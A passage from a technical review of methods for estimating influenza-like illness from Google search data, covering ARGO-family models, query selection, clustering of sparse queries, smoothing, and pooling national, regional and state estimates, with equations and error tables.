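where $c$ depends on $\lambda$. Suppose three queries have ordinary coefficients of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.1, and $c$ is 0.2. The penalised coefficients are 0.7, 0.1 and 0, so the third query drops out of the model. An L2 penalty, which charges for the square of each coefficient, would divide all three by the same number. Dividing by 1.2, for example, gives 0.75, 0.25 and 0.08, and every query stays in.

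The choice of penalty greatly affected ARGO's error on the data from 2007 to 2009, which the researchers used to design the model. With the L1 penalty, ARGO's MSE was 0.41 times that of the persistence baseline, which repeats last week's figure. With an L2 penalty it was 1.36 times the baseline's, and with both penalties combined it was 0.45 times.

ARGO repeats its calculation every week using the latest 104 weeks of data, so it can drop a query that has stopped following flu or shift weight between searches and past %ILI. When the 2009 pandemic began in spring, past %ILI suggested a quiet week and ARGO's estimate was too low. By the following week, ARGO had shifted some weight to searches. At the height of the 2012–13 season, when searches surged, ARGO also missed the peak, but only by one week.

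Yang and colleagues found candidate queries with Google Correlate, which returned the queries whose history best matched a data series the user uploaded. They first uploaded %ILI up to March 2009. The 100 best matches included "basketball standings", "march vacation" and "virginia wrestling", and ARGO often gave such queries a weight of zero. When they repeated the search with data up to May 2010, nearly all the matches concerned flu or fever. The pandemic had brought flu outside the basketball season, which separated flu queries from seasonal ones better than more ordinary winters would have. Google closed the tool in 2019, and many later studies still start from these lists.

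On average, ARGO used 14 of the 100 queries each week, while a similar earlier method without a year of past %ILI used 38. ARGO probably used fewer because last week's and last year's figures already contain much of what the other queries would add.

From March 2009 to July 2015, ARGO's MSE was 0.37 times that of persistence. The ratio ranged from 0.09 in 2013–14 to 0.65 in the mild 2011–12 season. A model using only the last three weeks of %ILI had a ratio of 0.92, so searches seem to account for much of the improvement, although that model also lacked ARGO's longer %ILI history.

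The researchers then reran the test with %ILI as CDC had published it at the time. ARGO's typical error rose only from 0.21 to 0.22 percentage points, while persistence's rose from 0.35 to 0.39, so the relative MSE fell to about 0.32. At least for the nation, tests with revised figures seem to understate ARGO's advantage over persistence.

All of this concerns national data, where zeros are rare. In a small state, the L1 penalty would probably drop most queries, because noise shrinks their coefficients towards zero before the penalty applies. Dropping them protects the estimate from bad data but also discards any information they contained.

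### Judging queries by their meaning

Correlation can't distinguish a query about flu from one about winter, but a person easily can. In *Enhancing Feature Selection Using Word Embeddings*, Lampos, Zou and Cox (2017) automated this judgment for 35,572 queries in England using word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words used in similar contexts have similar lists. They trained the embeddings on 215 million British tweets, assuming that people phrase tweets and searches in similarly informal ways.

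The researchers averaged the lists for the words in each query $Q$. They then compared the result with words close to the idea of having flu, such as "fever", "flu medicine" and "gp", and with words that should count against a query: "ebola", "wikipedia" and "bieber", the last because of "Bieber fever". The score was

$$S(Q) = \frac{\sum_i \cos(Q, P_i)}{\sum_j \cos(Q, N_j) + 0.001}$$

where $P_i$ are the wanted words, $N_j$ are the unwanted ones, and the cosine, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, measures how similar two lists are. The best filter kept queries that scored more than one standard deviation above the average and also had a correlation above 0.30 with the official figures.

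The table shows the average error in doctor consultations for flu-like illness per 100,000 people over three seasons, 2012–13 to 2014–15. All four versions used an elastic net, which combines the L1 and L2 penalties.

| Filter | Candidate queries | MAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35,572 | 4.44 |
| Meaning | 303 | 3.01 |
| Correlation | 165 | 2.14 |
| Meaning and correlation | 168 | 1.88 |

Correlation alone was a better filter than meaning alone. Adding meaning as a second filter reduced the error by another 12%, but this reduction was not statistically significant. With a Gaussian process, a flexible method that can fit curved relations, the reduction was 28.7% and significant. Lampos, Miller and colleagues (2015) had already used that method on US data in *Advances in nowcasting influenza-like illness rates using search query logs*. The thresholds in the table are those that worked best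 in the test seasons, so a forecaster setting them in advance would probably have done somewhat worse.

The meaning filter removed queries including "heating oil", "low cost flights", "snow rock" and the names of several people. One query about a celebrity had accounted for nearly half of an overestimate in the third week of the 2012–13 season. The filter also removed "flu season" and "flu vaccine nhs", which are about flu but which healthy people often type.

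A query can be about flu and still be a bad predictor. In *Estimating influenza incidence using search query deceptiveness and generalized ridge regression*, Priedhorsky, Daughton and colleagues (2019) give examples such as "flu contagious" and "how long are you contagious". Each matched national %ILI well from 2011 to 2014, but models based on them severely overestimated the peaks of the next two seasons. Few filters based on meaning would exclude "flu contagious".

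Priedhorsky and colleagues preferred to treat meaning as a matter of degree. They started with the Wikipedia article on influenza and the 572 articles it links to, and turned each title into a query. They then counted how many levels of Wikipedia's category tree separate each article from "Influenza", on a scale from 1 to 7. The regression charged more for distant queries:

$$\sum_t\Bigl(y_t - \beta_0 - \sum_i \beta_i x_{i,t}\Bigr)^2 + \lambda\sum_i \kappa_i\,\beta_i^2$$

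In one version, $\kappa_i$ was 0.0025 for the closest queries and 0.90 for the most distant, such as "george w bush". A distant query could still enter the model, but it needed far stronger evidence than a close one.

The new penalty typically improved accuracy by a factor of about two on artificial search data, for which the researchers knew exactly how misleading each series was. It typically improved accuracy by only 6% on real data for search topics, and some versions did worse than a penalty that ignored meaning. The real topics all came from links in an article on influenza, so few were far from the subject. Distance in Wikipedia is also only a rough guide to which correlations will last.

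Neither study helps much with sparse queries. Lampos and colleagues studied England as a whole. Priedhorsky and colleagues used US national data and excluded every query with zeros in more than two thirds of the weeks. Even with national data, this removed 116 of their 573 queries. Filtering queries by meaning should help more in a small state, because chance correlations are more common there and a query's wording is no less informative, but neither study tested this.

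### Penalising queries in groups

Many queries are near copies of each other, such as "treat flu", "treat the flu" and "how to treat the flu". An L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the others, and noise can decide which one it keeps. Ning, Hussain and Wang (2024), in *Incorporating connectivity among Internet search data for enhanced influenza-like illness tracking*, changed ARGO's penalty so that it treats similar queries partly as a unit. Their model, ARGO-C, first sorts 161 queries and topics into 45 groups by the correlation between their search histories. It then uses the penalty

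$$\lambda\Bigl[0.95\Bigl(\sum_s|\gamma_s| + \sum_j|\beta_j|\Bigr) + 0.05\sum_{k=1}^{45}\sqrt{p_k}\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_{j \in G_k}\beta_j^2}\Bigr]$$

where the $\gamma_s$ are the coefficients of past %ILI, $G_k$ is group $k$ and $p_k$ is the number of queries in it. The last term can set all the coefficients in a group to zero at once, so a group of useless queries tends to leave the model together.

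The groups don't always match what a person would choose. "Flu texas" was grouped with "flu report", perhaps because the same news stories lead people to search for both. In an earlier list, "flu treatment" and "treat flu" were in different groups.

Ning and colleagues compared ARGO-C with the existing ARGO-family model, which uses the ordinary L1 penalty, at each of the national, regional and state levels. The table shows their results converted to MSE relative to persistence. The national and regional tests run from March 2009 to March 2020, and the state test starts in 2014.

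| | Nation | Regions | States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary L1 penalty (ARGO, ARGO2, ARGOX) | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Grouped penalty (ARGO-C) | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| Reduction in MSE from grouping | 11% | 8% | 3% |

The researchers expected grouping to help most with the noisy data of small places, but the gain was smallest there, although ARGO-C still had the lowest MSE in 42 of the 51 places. The larger national gain is less certain. In a resampling test, ARGO-C's typical error was 7% lower than ARGO's, with a standard error of 5 percentage points, and ARGO was more accurate in three of the ten seasons after the pandemic.

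A likely reason for the small gain in the states is that the grouped penalty changes the coefficients but not the data. If three similar queries are each zero in most weeks, they are still zero in those weeks after being grouped.

Groups can also help researchers choose a stable set of queries in advance. In *Learning from pandemics*, Mesquita, Loureiro and colleagues (2026) sorted 42 flu queries into three groups by how people searched during the 2009 pandemic, when illness and media attention peaked at different times. They used each group to estimate laboratory-confirmed flu cases in the United States in later seasons. In five of six tests, one group of nine queries, including "flu symptoms" and "flu treatment", did at least as well as all 42 together. This group explained 90–97% of the variation in cases, depending on the test, while random sets of nine explained 56–81% on average.

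The researchers identified the best group from its results in the later seasons, which biases the comparison in its favor. But it also had the highest correlation with cases during the pandemic, so a forecaster could have chosen it in 2010. The L1 penalty was about as accurate but picked different queries from season to season. Mesquita and colleagues prefer a fixed group because people can understand and check it. Their method offers little for small states as it stands, because they began by discarding queries with many zeros and tested only national data.

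### Asking Google for a combined count

Djorno and colleagues used groups of queries to change the search data itself. Google Trends accepts a plus sign between queries and returns the volume of searches that match any of them. Google applies its privacy threshold to this combined volume, so it can report several queries together even when each is too rare to report alone.

Requesting sparse queries together can help, as an invented example shows. Suppose Google's sample for a state contains an average of two searches a week for each of three queries, and Google reports any count below five as zero. Each query will be zero in about 95% of weeks. A researcher who downloads the three series separately and adds them up will still have zeros in about 85% of weeks, because the sum is zero whenever all three are. If the researcher instead requests the three queries combined, the expected count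 is six, and Google reports zero in only about 29% of weeks. The relative sampling noise also falls, from 71% for one query to 41% for the combination.

Djorno and colleagues show a real case from Tennessee:

| Search data | Zeros |
| --- | --- |
| "cold virus" | 96% |
| "high fever" | 63% |
| "symptoms of pneumonia" | 86% |
| The three downloaded series added up | 60% |
| Combined volume from Google | 40% |

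The combined series also had clear seasonal patterns that the researchers could not see in the separate ones. A rule that discarded queries with zeros in more than two thirds of their data would have kept only "high fever".

The method treats each query according to its share of zeros in that state:

- It discards queries with more than 99% zeros.
- It keeps queries with up to 30% zeros as separate predictors.
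- It sorts the rest into clusters and requests the combined volume of each cluster.

It also removes near duplicates such as "flu and cold" and "cold and flu", which Google counts as the same search. To cluster the remaining queries, the researchers defined the distance between two queries as 1 minus their correlation. The procedure starts with each query in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose union adds the least variation. The researchers chose the number of clusters beyond which adding more made little difference.

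Across all places, grouping turned 8,841 sparse queries into 341 clusters, about 26 queries each. Most clusters had no more than 10% zeros. Adding the 814 queries that were complete enough to keep gave 1,155 series, about 22 per place.

A drawback of combining queries is that a model can give each cluster only one weight, and common queries dominate the cluster, as they dominated the single sum used in Google Flu Trends. A popular query that responds to the news can therefore distort a whole cluster. Clustering by correlation makes this less likely, but it can still happen, and the researchers acknowledge that some clusters contained unrelated terms.

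### Smoothing without looking ahead

Clusters are still noisy, so the next step is to smooth them. Many smoothing methods use the weeks before and after each value, but the current week has no later weeks to use. A retrospective test that smooths the whole series at once therefore uses later data that a real-time estimate wouldn't have. An average of recent weeks avoids this problem but reacts late. If searches rise from 2 to 4 to 8 over three weeks, the average in the third week is only 4.7.

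Djorno and colleagues fitted a smoothing spline, a flexible curve $f$ that minimises

$$\sum_{t}(x_t - f_t)^2 + \lambda\int (f''_t)^2\,dt$$

over a window of recent weeks. The first term keeps the curve close to the search data $x_t$, and the second penalises sharp bends. They took the curve's value in the latest week as the smoothed figure, then moved the window forward a week and fitted a new curve. They chose $\lambda$ for each series by testing how well the curve predicted the following week in the training data, and they smoothed only the 622 series that were noisy enough to need it.

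They checked the result with 27 downloads of the same data, made over several months. In an example from Alaska, smoothing reduced the differences between downloads without changing the average pattern of peaks and troughs. Preserving that pattern is the more impressive result, because almost any smoothing would reduce the differences.

The last step removes long-term trends, which can come from changes in vocabulary or in Google's methods. The researchers used a statistical test to decide whether to leave each series unchanged, subtract a straight line or a curve, or convert it to week-to-week changes. They fitted the trends to training data only. In the series that needed a line or curve subtracted, the trend explained 77% of the variation on average before this step and 11% afterwards. Subtracting a line or smooth curve works better for gradual drift than for sudden changes such as Google's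 update of January 2022, because neither can match an abrupt jump.

### Does the processing improve estimates?

Djorno and colleagues tested the method on weekly hospital admissions for flu from October 2022 to April 2024. The figures came out a week late, so estimating one week beyond the latest figure amounted to a nowcast. With $\Delta y_t$ for the change in admissions since the previous week, their model was

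$$\Delta y_t = \mu + \phi\,\Delta y_{t-1} + \theta\,\varepsilon_{t-1} + \sum_k \beta_k x_{t,k} + \varepsilon_t$$

where the $x_{t,k}$ are the search series and $\varepsilon_{t-1}$ is the previous week's error. They refitted it every week to the latest 104 weeks. The baseline was the same model without searches, and the table gives MSE relative to it.

| Search data | Nation | States |
| --- | --- | --- |
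| Raw | 1.54 | 1.22 |
| Clustered | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Clustered and smoothed | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Clustered, smoothed and detrended | 0.42 | 0.76 |

Estimates that used raw search data were worse than estimates that used no searches. Fully processed data reduced the MSE by 58% for the nation and 24% for the states. Clustering accounted for most of the improvement at both levels. Smoothing reduced the remaining MSE by about 12% at each level, and removing trends reduced it by a further 7% for the nation and 4% for the states. Processed searches improved the estimates in 88% of the states, but raw searches improved them in only four places.

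Using raw data harmed the estimates more for the nation, where zeros are rare, than for the states, which suggests that zeros were not the main problem. The difference may be because national admissions follow a smoother curve, which makes the baseline relatively accurate, so any noise from the searches makes a larger difference. The national result also comes from a single series over two seasons, so a few bad weeks could have produced it.

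The comparison between raw and clustered data is not entirely fair, because the researchers filtered them differently. They kept the 2% of raw series and the 25% of clustered series that correlated most with admissions in the training data, up to a maximum of 35 per place. A typical place had roughly 550 raw series and 22 clustered ones, so this would leave about 11 raw predictors and five or six clustered ones. Because the raw predictors were chosen from 25 times as many candidates, they were more likely to include series that matched admissions by chance. Some of the improvement in the "clustered" row may come from having fewer candidates.

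The model also had no L1 penalty to shrink or remove bad predictors. Djorno and colleagues deliberately chose a simple model so that the effect of the processing would be visible. ARGO and its relatives have improved on persistence with unclustered queries at every level, so raw data can be useful in some models despite the poor results here. It remains unclear how much the processing would add to a model that already has a penalty.

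The statistical evidence for the nation is mixed. The comparison covered 80 weeks, and admissions changed quickly in only some of them. A t-test found no significant difference between the average errors with and without searches (p = 0.37), while a Diebold–Mariano test, which is designed for comparing forecasts, found a barely significant one (p = 0.044). For the states, a t-test on 4,080 errors gave a p-value of about 0.000003. This p-value overstates the certainty because the test treats the errors as independent, although an epidemic can cause errors in many states in the same week.

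The training data had weaknesses too. Hospitals have had to report flu admissions only since February 2022, so the researchers used ILINet and another CDC surveillance system to extend the series back to 2012. For the first estimates in the test, about two thirds of the training window predated mandatory reporting.

The state average of 0.76 probably describes large states better than small ones. The researchers measured errors in numbers of admissions and summed their squares across all states before taking the ratio. If California has 50 times as many admissions as Wyoming, the same percentage error in California adds 2,500 times as much to the total. The 88% figure shows that most small states improved, but it doesn't measure by how much.

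In the smallest states, even a cluster of related searches can be too rare to report. A few clusters still had zeros in more than 90% of weeks, and estimating flu activity in those places requires search data from elsewhere.

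## How does combining national, regional and state data improve a state's estimate?

Search data from a single state are noisy. Regional and national data are less noisy but partly reflect flu activity in other places, so combining them with the state's own data reduces noise but adds some bias. This tradeoff is worthwhile when the state's own data are poor and its epidemic resembles those around it.

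Suppose a state's searches give an estimate with error variance $v_s$, and its region's searches give one with a smaller error variance $v_r$. The region's true %ILI differs from the state's by an average squared amount $b^2$. If a forecaster gives the regional estimate a weight of $w$ and the state estimate the rest, and the errors are independent, then

$$MSE = (1-w)^2 v_s + w^2\,(v_r + b^2)$$

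which is smallest when $w = v_s/(v_s + v_r + b^2)$. The table assumes that $v_s$ is 0.5 and $v_r$ is 0.1. Without pooling, the MSE would be 0.50.

| Typical difference between state and region | Best weight on the region | MSE with the best weight | MSE with a weight of 1/3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 points | 72% | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 1 point | 31% | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 2 points | 11% | 0.45 | 0.68 |

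Pooling with the best weight always helps, though not by much if the region is very different from the state. A fixed weight of one third makes the estimate worse once the typical difference exceeds about 1.5 points.

A model can easily correct for a constant difference between a state and its region. If the state's flu activity is usually a point higher, the model can learn that gap and subtract it. Differences that change over time are harder to handle, such as when flu reaches the state three weeks before the rest of the region.

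### ARGO2 for the regions

Ning and colleagues' ARGO2 model estimates %ILI for the HHS regions in two steps. The first step estimates each region's %ILI from that region's searches alone, with an L1 penalty to remove sparse or irrelevant queries. It also estimates national %ILI with the earlier model, ARGO. The second step combines the latest change in each region's official %ILI with the region's search estimate and the national estimate. It does this for all ten regions together, so a rise in one region can affect the estimate for another.

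A forecaster could replace the searches in the first step with another source of preliminary estimates without changing the second step. Yang and colleagues built ARGOX for the states. It keeps this two-step design but adds a third geographic level and partly compensates for sparse search data.

### Mixing regional searches into state data

Before fitting any model, ARGOX replaces a state's series for each query with a weighted average:

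$$\tilde{x}_{state} = \tfrac{2}{3}\,x_{state} + \tfrac{1}{3}\,x_{region}$$

Yang and colleagues call this regional enrichment. The regional series is a population-weighted average of the series for the region's states. If a query has an index of 0 in Wyoming and 30 in Region 8, the enriched value for Wyoming is 10. If Wyoming's series is zero in nearly every week, the enriched series is almost a scaled-down copy of the regional one, so the model is in effect using the region's searches.

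Enrichment changes little for a state that has most of its region's people. California's own data carry about 92% of the weight in its enriched series, because most people in Region 9 live there. Wyoming has only about 5% of the people in Region 8, so nearly a third of the weight in its series goes to other states.

Yang and colleagues do not derive the weights of 2/3 and 1/3, or report how ARGOX performs without enrichment. Every enriched state gets the same weights, although the best weights for a state depend on how noisy its data are and how much it differs from its region. The averages also combine data on different scales, because Google sets each state's peak to 100.

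### A first estimate for each state

ARGOX next fits a separate regression for each state:

$$\text{logit}(p_t) = \beta_0 + \sum_i \beta_i \ln(1 + \tilde{x}_{i,t}) + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the state's official %ILI in week $t$, written as a proportion, and $\tilde{x}_{i,t}$ is the enriched index for query $i$. The regression uses the latest 104 weeks and an L1 penalty. Cross-validation sets the size of the penalty by trying several values and keeping the one that predicts best on weeks left out of the fitting.

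Unlike ARGO, this regression doesn't use past %ILI, so a state's first estimate comes from searches alone. The regional estimate, from the first step of ARGO2, also uses only searches. The national estimate comes from ARGO, so it does use past %ILI.

### Combining the estimates

The second step estimates the change in a state's %ILI since last week, $Z_t = p_t - p_{t-1}$, and adds it to last week's official figure. It uses four inputs for each state:

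- the previous week's change, $Z_{t-1}$
- the state search estimate minus last week's official figure for the state
- the regional estimate minus the same figure
- the national estimate minus the same figure

The last three inputs each estimate how much the state's %ILI has changed since its last official figure. For example, if the national estimate is 3.4% and the state's last official figure was 3.0%, the national input is a rise of 0.4 points.

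ARGOX combines the inputs with the best linear predictor, which is the weighted sum with the smallest possible mean squared error:

$$\hat{Z}_t = \mu_Z + \Sigma_{ZW}\,\Sigma_{WW}^{-1}\,(W_t - \mu_W)$$

$W_t$ is the list of inputs, and $\mu_Z$ and $\mu_W$ are the averages of the change and the inputs over the two training years. $\Sigma_{ZW}$ contains the covariances between the inputs and the change, and $\Sigma_{WW}$ contains the variances and covariances of the inputs. The formula is ordinary regression when there is a single input. When there are several, the inverse of $\Sigma_{WW}$ reduces the weight of inputs that are noisy or that repeat each other.

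Subtracting $\mu_W$ removes any constant gap between the state and the nation but doesn't fully remove a proportional one. If a state's %ILI is always double the national figure, the gap in winter is much wider than its two-year average, so the national reading will still be too low for the state at the peak.

The formula also gives the variance of the error that remains:

$$\text{Var}(Z_t \mid W_t) = \Sigma_{ZZ} - \Sigma_{ZW}\,\Sigma_{WW}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{WZ}$$

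where $\Sigma_{ZZ}$ is the variance of the change, and $\Sigma_{WZ}$ is $\Sigma_{ZW}$ with its rows and columns exchanged.

### An example with one state

Suppose a state's official %ILI was 3.0% last week, and its weekly change has an average of zero and a variance of 0.25. The table shows this week's three estimates and leaves out the previous week's change to keep the example short.

| Source | Estimate of the state's %ILI | Error variance |
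| --- | --- | --- |
| State searches | 3.9% | 0.5 |
| Region | 3.5% | 0.2 |
| Nation | 3.4% | 0.3 |

If the errors are independent of each other and of the true change, the best linear predictor weights each source by 1 divided by its variance. The assumption that nothing has changed counts as a fourth source, with a reading of zero and a variance of 0.25:

$$\hat{Z} = \frac{0.9/0.5 + 0.5/0.2 + 0.4/0.3}{1/0.25 + 1/0.5 + 1/0.2 + 1/0.3} = \frac{5.63}{14.33} \approx 0.39$$

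The pooled estimate is therefore 3.39%, with an error variance of $1/14.33$, or 0.070. Last week's figure has 28% of the weight, the state's searches 14%, the region 35% and the nation 23%.

With the state's searches alone, the estimate would be 3.30% and its variance 0.167. The pooled estimate is higher, although the regional and national estimates are both lower than the state's. The formula keeps the estimate close to last week's figure when the only evidence of a rise is one noisy reading of 3.9%, but moves it further when three readings all indicate a rise. Pooling also narrows the 95% interval from about ±0.80 points to ±0.52.

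### Estimating the covariances from two years of data

In practice, these variances are unknown and have to be estimated. ARGOX estimates 44 places together, with four inputs for each place, or 176 in all. $\Sigma_{WW}$ therefore has 15,576 distinct entries, and $\Sigma_{ZW}$ has another 7,744. With only 104 weeks of data, a direct estimate of $\Sigma_{WW}$ has no inverse, so the formula can't be used.

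Yang and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns with two assumptions. First, they assume that throughout the training period, each week's changes have the same covariance matrix, $\Sigma_{ZZ}$, and the covariance between one week's changes and the next week's is $\rho\,\Sigma_{ZZ}$, with the same number $\rho$ for every place. Second, they assume that the errors of the state, regional and national estimates are independent of each other and of the true change.

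Most of the covariances then follow from simple algebra. The state reading, for example, is the true change plus the error of the search estimate:

$$\hat{p}^{\,state}_t - p_{t-1} = Z_t + (\hat{p}^{\,state}_t - p_t)$$

Since the error is independent of $Z_t$, the covariance between this reading and the change is just $\Sigma_{ZZ}$. The same holds for the regional and national readings. Write $R^{i}$ for the reading from source $i$ (state, region or nation) and $\Sigma^{i}$ for the covariance matrix of that source's errors. The covariances among the inputs follow in the same way:

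$$\text{Var}(R^{i}) = \Sigma_{ZZ} + \Sigma^{i}$$

$$\text{Cov}(R^{i}, R^{j}) = \Sigma_{ZZ} \quad \text{for two different sources}$$

$$\text{Cov}(Z_{t-1}, R^{i}) = \rho\,\Sigma_{ZZ}$$

Two readings vary together only because both contain the true change. The three error matrices and $\Sigma_{ZZ}$ each have 990 distinct entries, so including $\rho$, there are 3,961 numbers to estimate instead of 23,320.

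That is still a lot to learn from two years, so ARGOX also shrinks the result. It averages the structured matrix with a diagonal matrix $D_{WW}$, which contains only the variances of the inputs as measured in the data:

$$\hat{Z}_t = \mu_Z + \tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_{ZW}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\Sigma_{WW} + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{WW}\right)^{-1}(W_t - \mu_W)$$

Shrinkage halves every covariance but leaves the variances roughly unchanged, so the model relies more on last week's figure. In the one-state example, the weight on that figure would rise from 28% to 53%, and the estimate would fall from 3.39% to 3.26%. If the example's variances were exactly right, shrinkage would increase the true error variance from 0.070 to 0.092. It can improve real estimates only because covariances estimated from two years of data are unreliable.

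ARGO2 uses the same shrinkage and similar assumptions. With ten regions and three inputs each, it has far fewer covariances to estimate. Ning and colleagues tried letting $\rho$ differ between regions, but this did not help.

### Seven states on their own

Yang and colleagues doubted that pooling with other states would improve the estimates for seven states. Two were Alaska and Hawaii, which are far from the rest of the country. To find the other five, they regressed each place's %ILI on the figures for the other places, the other regions and the nation. Maine, Montana, North Dakota, South Dakota and Vermont had the lowest R-squared, the share of variation that the regression explains. The regressions used data from October 2010 to September 2014, before the test period, so the choice did not depend on the results.

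A low R-squared can mean that a state's epidemics differ from those elsewhere, or that its official figure is noisy. Osthus found that North Dakota's figure was among the noisiest. Last week's figure is a poor guide in a noisy state, so outside information could be more useful there.

For these seven states, ARGOX uses three inputs: the previous week's change, the state's search estimate and the national estimate. It leaves out the regional estimate, other states' data and regional enrichment. With so few inputs, it can estimate the covariances directly from two years of data without assuming independent errors, though it still applies shrinkage.

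Enrichment skips many of the states that most need better search data, including Alaska, Montana, North Dakota, South Dakota and Vermont, which are among the seven places with the highest share of zeros.

In Yang and colleagues' results for individual places from 2014 to 2020, the seven states without joint estimates had a total mean squared error 12% lower than the persistence baseline's. For the other 44 places, it was about 31% lower. This difference doesn't show that joint estimation would have helped the seven, because the researchers picked most of them for being hard to estimate from other places' data. Joint estimates for these states would have settled the question, but the researchers did not report any.

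### Results at three levels

From March 2009 to March 2018, ARGO2's mean squared error (MSE) averaged 0.149 across the ten regions, 35% lower than the 0.231 for persistence. From October 2014 to March 2020, ARGOX's MSE averaged 0.340 across its 51 places, 28% lower than the 0.473 for persistence. Mean absolute error was only 16% lower than for persistence in the regions and 13% lower in the states. The larger reduction in MSE suggests that the models mainly reduce the large errors that persistence makes when flu changes quickly.

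The table adds ARGO's national results, which Yang and colleagues published in 2015. It also compares the three models in 2014–15, the only full season that all three tests cover.

| | Nation (ARGO) | Regions (ARGO2) | States (ARGOX) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full test period | 2009–2015 | 2009–2018 | 2014–2020 |
| Persistence MSE | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Model MSE | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Relative MSE | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
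| Persistence MSE, 2014–15 | 0.22 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Model MSE, 2014–15 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| Relative MSE, 2014–15 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

The full periods differ, so the relative MSEs in the fourth row are only roughly comparable. The single-season results avoid this problem and show the same ranking. ARGO2 also had a lower relative MSE than ARGOX in each of the next three seasons.

The gap between the nation and the regions may be less stable. The 2014–15 season was one of ARGO's best. In the later comparison by Ning, Hussain and Wang, which ran to March 2020, the ratio was 0.55 for the nation and 0.69 for the regions. The states' ratio of 0.72 also includes noise in their official figures, which no model can predict.

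The small loss from region to state is the most encouraging result. In 2014–15, the relative MSE of Google Flu Trends rose from 0.91 in the regions to 3.29 in the states. For the ARGO family, it rose only from 0.62 to 0.73. The MSE still doubled, but most of this was because state %ILI is harder to estimate:

$$\frac{0.488}{0.248} \approx \frac{0.665}{0.400} \times \frac{0.734}{0.620} \approx 1.7 \times 1.2$$

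The second factor, which measures lost skill, was 3.6 for Google Flu Trends. Pooling explains only part of the difference. ARGOX also starts from the state's own latest official figure, which by itself prevents the large, persistent errors that Google Flu Trends made in states such as Kentucky.

Yang and colleagues did not test versions of ARGOX without the regional or national estimate, so we can't tell from their results how much each level contributes. ARGOX also had a lower MSE than the models in *Improved state-level influenza nowcasting in the United States*, but those models differ from it in several ways.

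### Where pooling helped most

Over the whole period, ARGOX's MSE was furthest below that of persistence in Virginia (57% lower), South Carolina (54%), Georgia (50%) and North Carolina (48%). These four states are neighbors, as we would expect if pooling works best among places with similar epidemics.

ARGO2's largest regional improvement over persistence was in Region 5, around the Great Lakes, where its MSE was 51% lower. Ning and colleagues suggest this is because %ILI there is highly correlated with %ILI in neighbouring regions. Better official data may be another reason, since Kandula and Shaman found that Region 5's first-published figures were unusually close to the final ones.

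The gains are less dependable in a single season. In 24 of the 306 combinations of place and season, ARGOX had a higher MSE than persistence. Eight of these were in 2014–15 and only one was in 2017–18, when persistence had large errors in most places.

The exception in 2017–18 was Washington DC, where ARGOX had an MSE of 1.53 and persistence had an MSE of 0.70. The year before, persistence had an MSE of 4.8 there, so the city's %ILI had become much steadier. ARGOX was still being trained on two years of erratic data, which probably made it predict larger changes than occurred.

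### A test on a season the model had not seen

Researchers who design a model on past seasons can unintentionally fit it to those seasons, for example by trying several versions and keeping the one with the best results. This can happen even if every estimate uses only earlier data. Ning and colleagues guarded against it by finalizing ARGO2's method on December 26, 2016, and treating the 2017–18 season as a separate test.

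ARGO2 had an MSE of 0.278 that season, compared with 0.669 for persistence. The relative MSE of 0.42 was the lowest of any season in the study. Persistence had its largest error since the 2009 pandemic, so ARGO2 had more room than usual to improve on it. The result is good evidence that the researchers had not merely fitted the design to earlier winters, although it covers only one season.

ARGOX has no equivalent test, because Yang and colleagues published the method after the whole test period had ended. Its relative MSE was also lowest in 2017–18, at 0.57.

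### How reliable are the intervals?

Both models give a 95% interval with each estimate. The official figure fell inside ARGO2's interval 95.0% of the time on average, ranging from 92.6% in Region 2 to 96.8% in Region 7. It fell inside ARGOX's interval 92.5% of the time on average, ranging from 86.7% in Kentucky to 95.8% in Idaho.

Coverage may be lower than these averages at the height of the season. Errors are usually larger when flu is changing quickly, but the intervals stay almost equally wide through summer and winter. Their width changes only as the training window moves, because the formula for the variance doesn't depend on the current week's inputs.

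In an average place, ARGOX's interval missed the official figure in about 21 of 285 weeks, which is a coverage of 92.5%. If all the misses fell in the ten weeks around each of the six winter peaks, coverage in those weeks would be about 65%. Actual coverage in those weeks is probably higher, but a health department should not assume it is 92.5% during an epidemic.

### Are the errors really independent?

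ARGOX assumes that the state, regional and national errors are independent. This assumption makes the model possible to estimate, but it can't be exactly true. News coverage can raise searches at all three levels in the same week. Regional searches also enter the model twice, once in the regional estimate and again when they are used to enrich the state's data. ARGOX also measures all three errors against the same official figure, so a chance jump in that figure makes all three estimates too low.

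The errors aren't independent of the true change either. Let $d_t$ be the amount by which a state's %ILI exceeds the nation's, with variance $\sigma_d^2$ and a correlation of $\varphi$ between one week and the next. Even a perfect national estimate has an error of $-d_t$ when ARGOX uses it for the state. Since the state's weekly change includes $d_t - d_{t-1}$, the covariance between the change and the error includes

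$$-\sigma_d^2\,(1-\varphi)$$

If $\sigma_d$ is 1 point and $\varphi$ is 0.9, this is −0.1. With a change variance of 0.25, ARGOX would set the covariance between the national reading and the state's change at 0.25, when the true value is 0.15. It would therefore give the national estimate too much weight. The error is greatest for a state whose %ILI often moves separately from the nation's.

The one-state example can show how much shared errors matter. Suppose 0.1 of each error variance comes from a cause common to all three estimates. The table compares the weights from the original example with the best possible weights.

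| | Error variance |
| --- | --- |
| What the model would calculate, assuming independence | 0.070 |
| True value with the same weights | 0.102 |
| True value with the best possible weights | 0.096 |

The wrong assumption barely affects the estimate, since better weights would reduce the error variance by only about 6%. But the model's 95% intervals would be too narrow, containing the true value only about 89% of the time.

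We can't tell from ARGOX's actual coverage of 92.5% whether this is happening, because shrinkage makes the intervals too wide, which can offset the narrowing and leave the coverage roughly right. In the example, ARGOX's formula would give a variance of 0.19 after shrinkage, about twice the true value if the errors were independent.

Ning and colleagues checked the assumptions behind ARGO2. Their structured matrix closely matched the one calculated directly from the data, and a bootstrap test, which repeatedly resamples the data, did not reject the structure. These results are reassuring for the regions, though a test with limited data can easily miss moderate correlations. Because ARGO2 estimates each region separately, it also assumes that search errors in different regions are independent. Separate estimates can still share an error if the same news story affects every region. ARGOX drops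 this assumption and estimates the covariances between states' search errors from the data.

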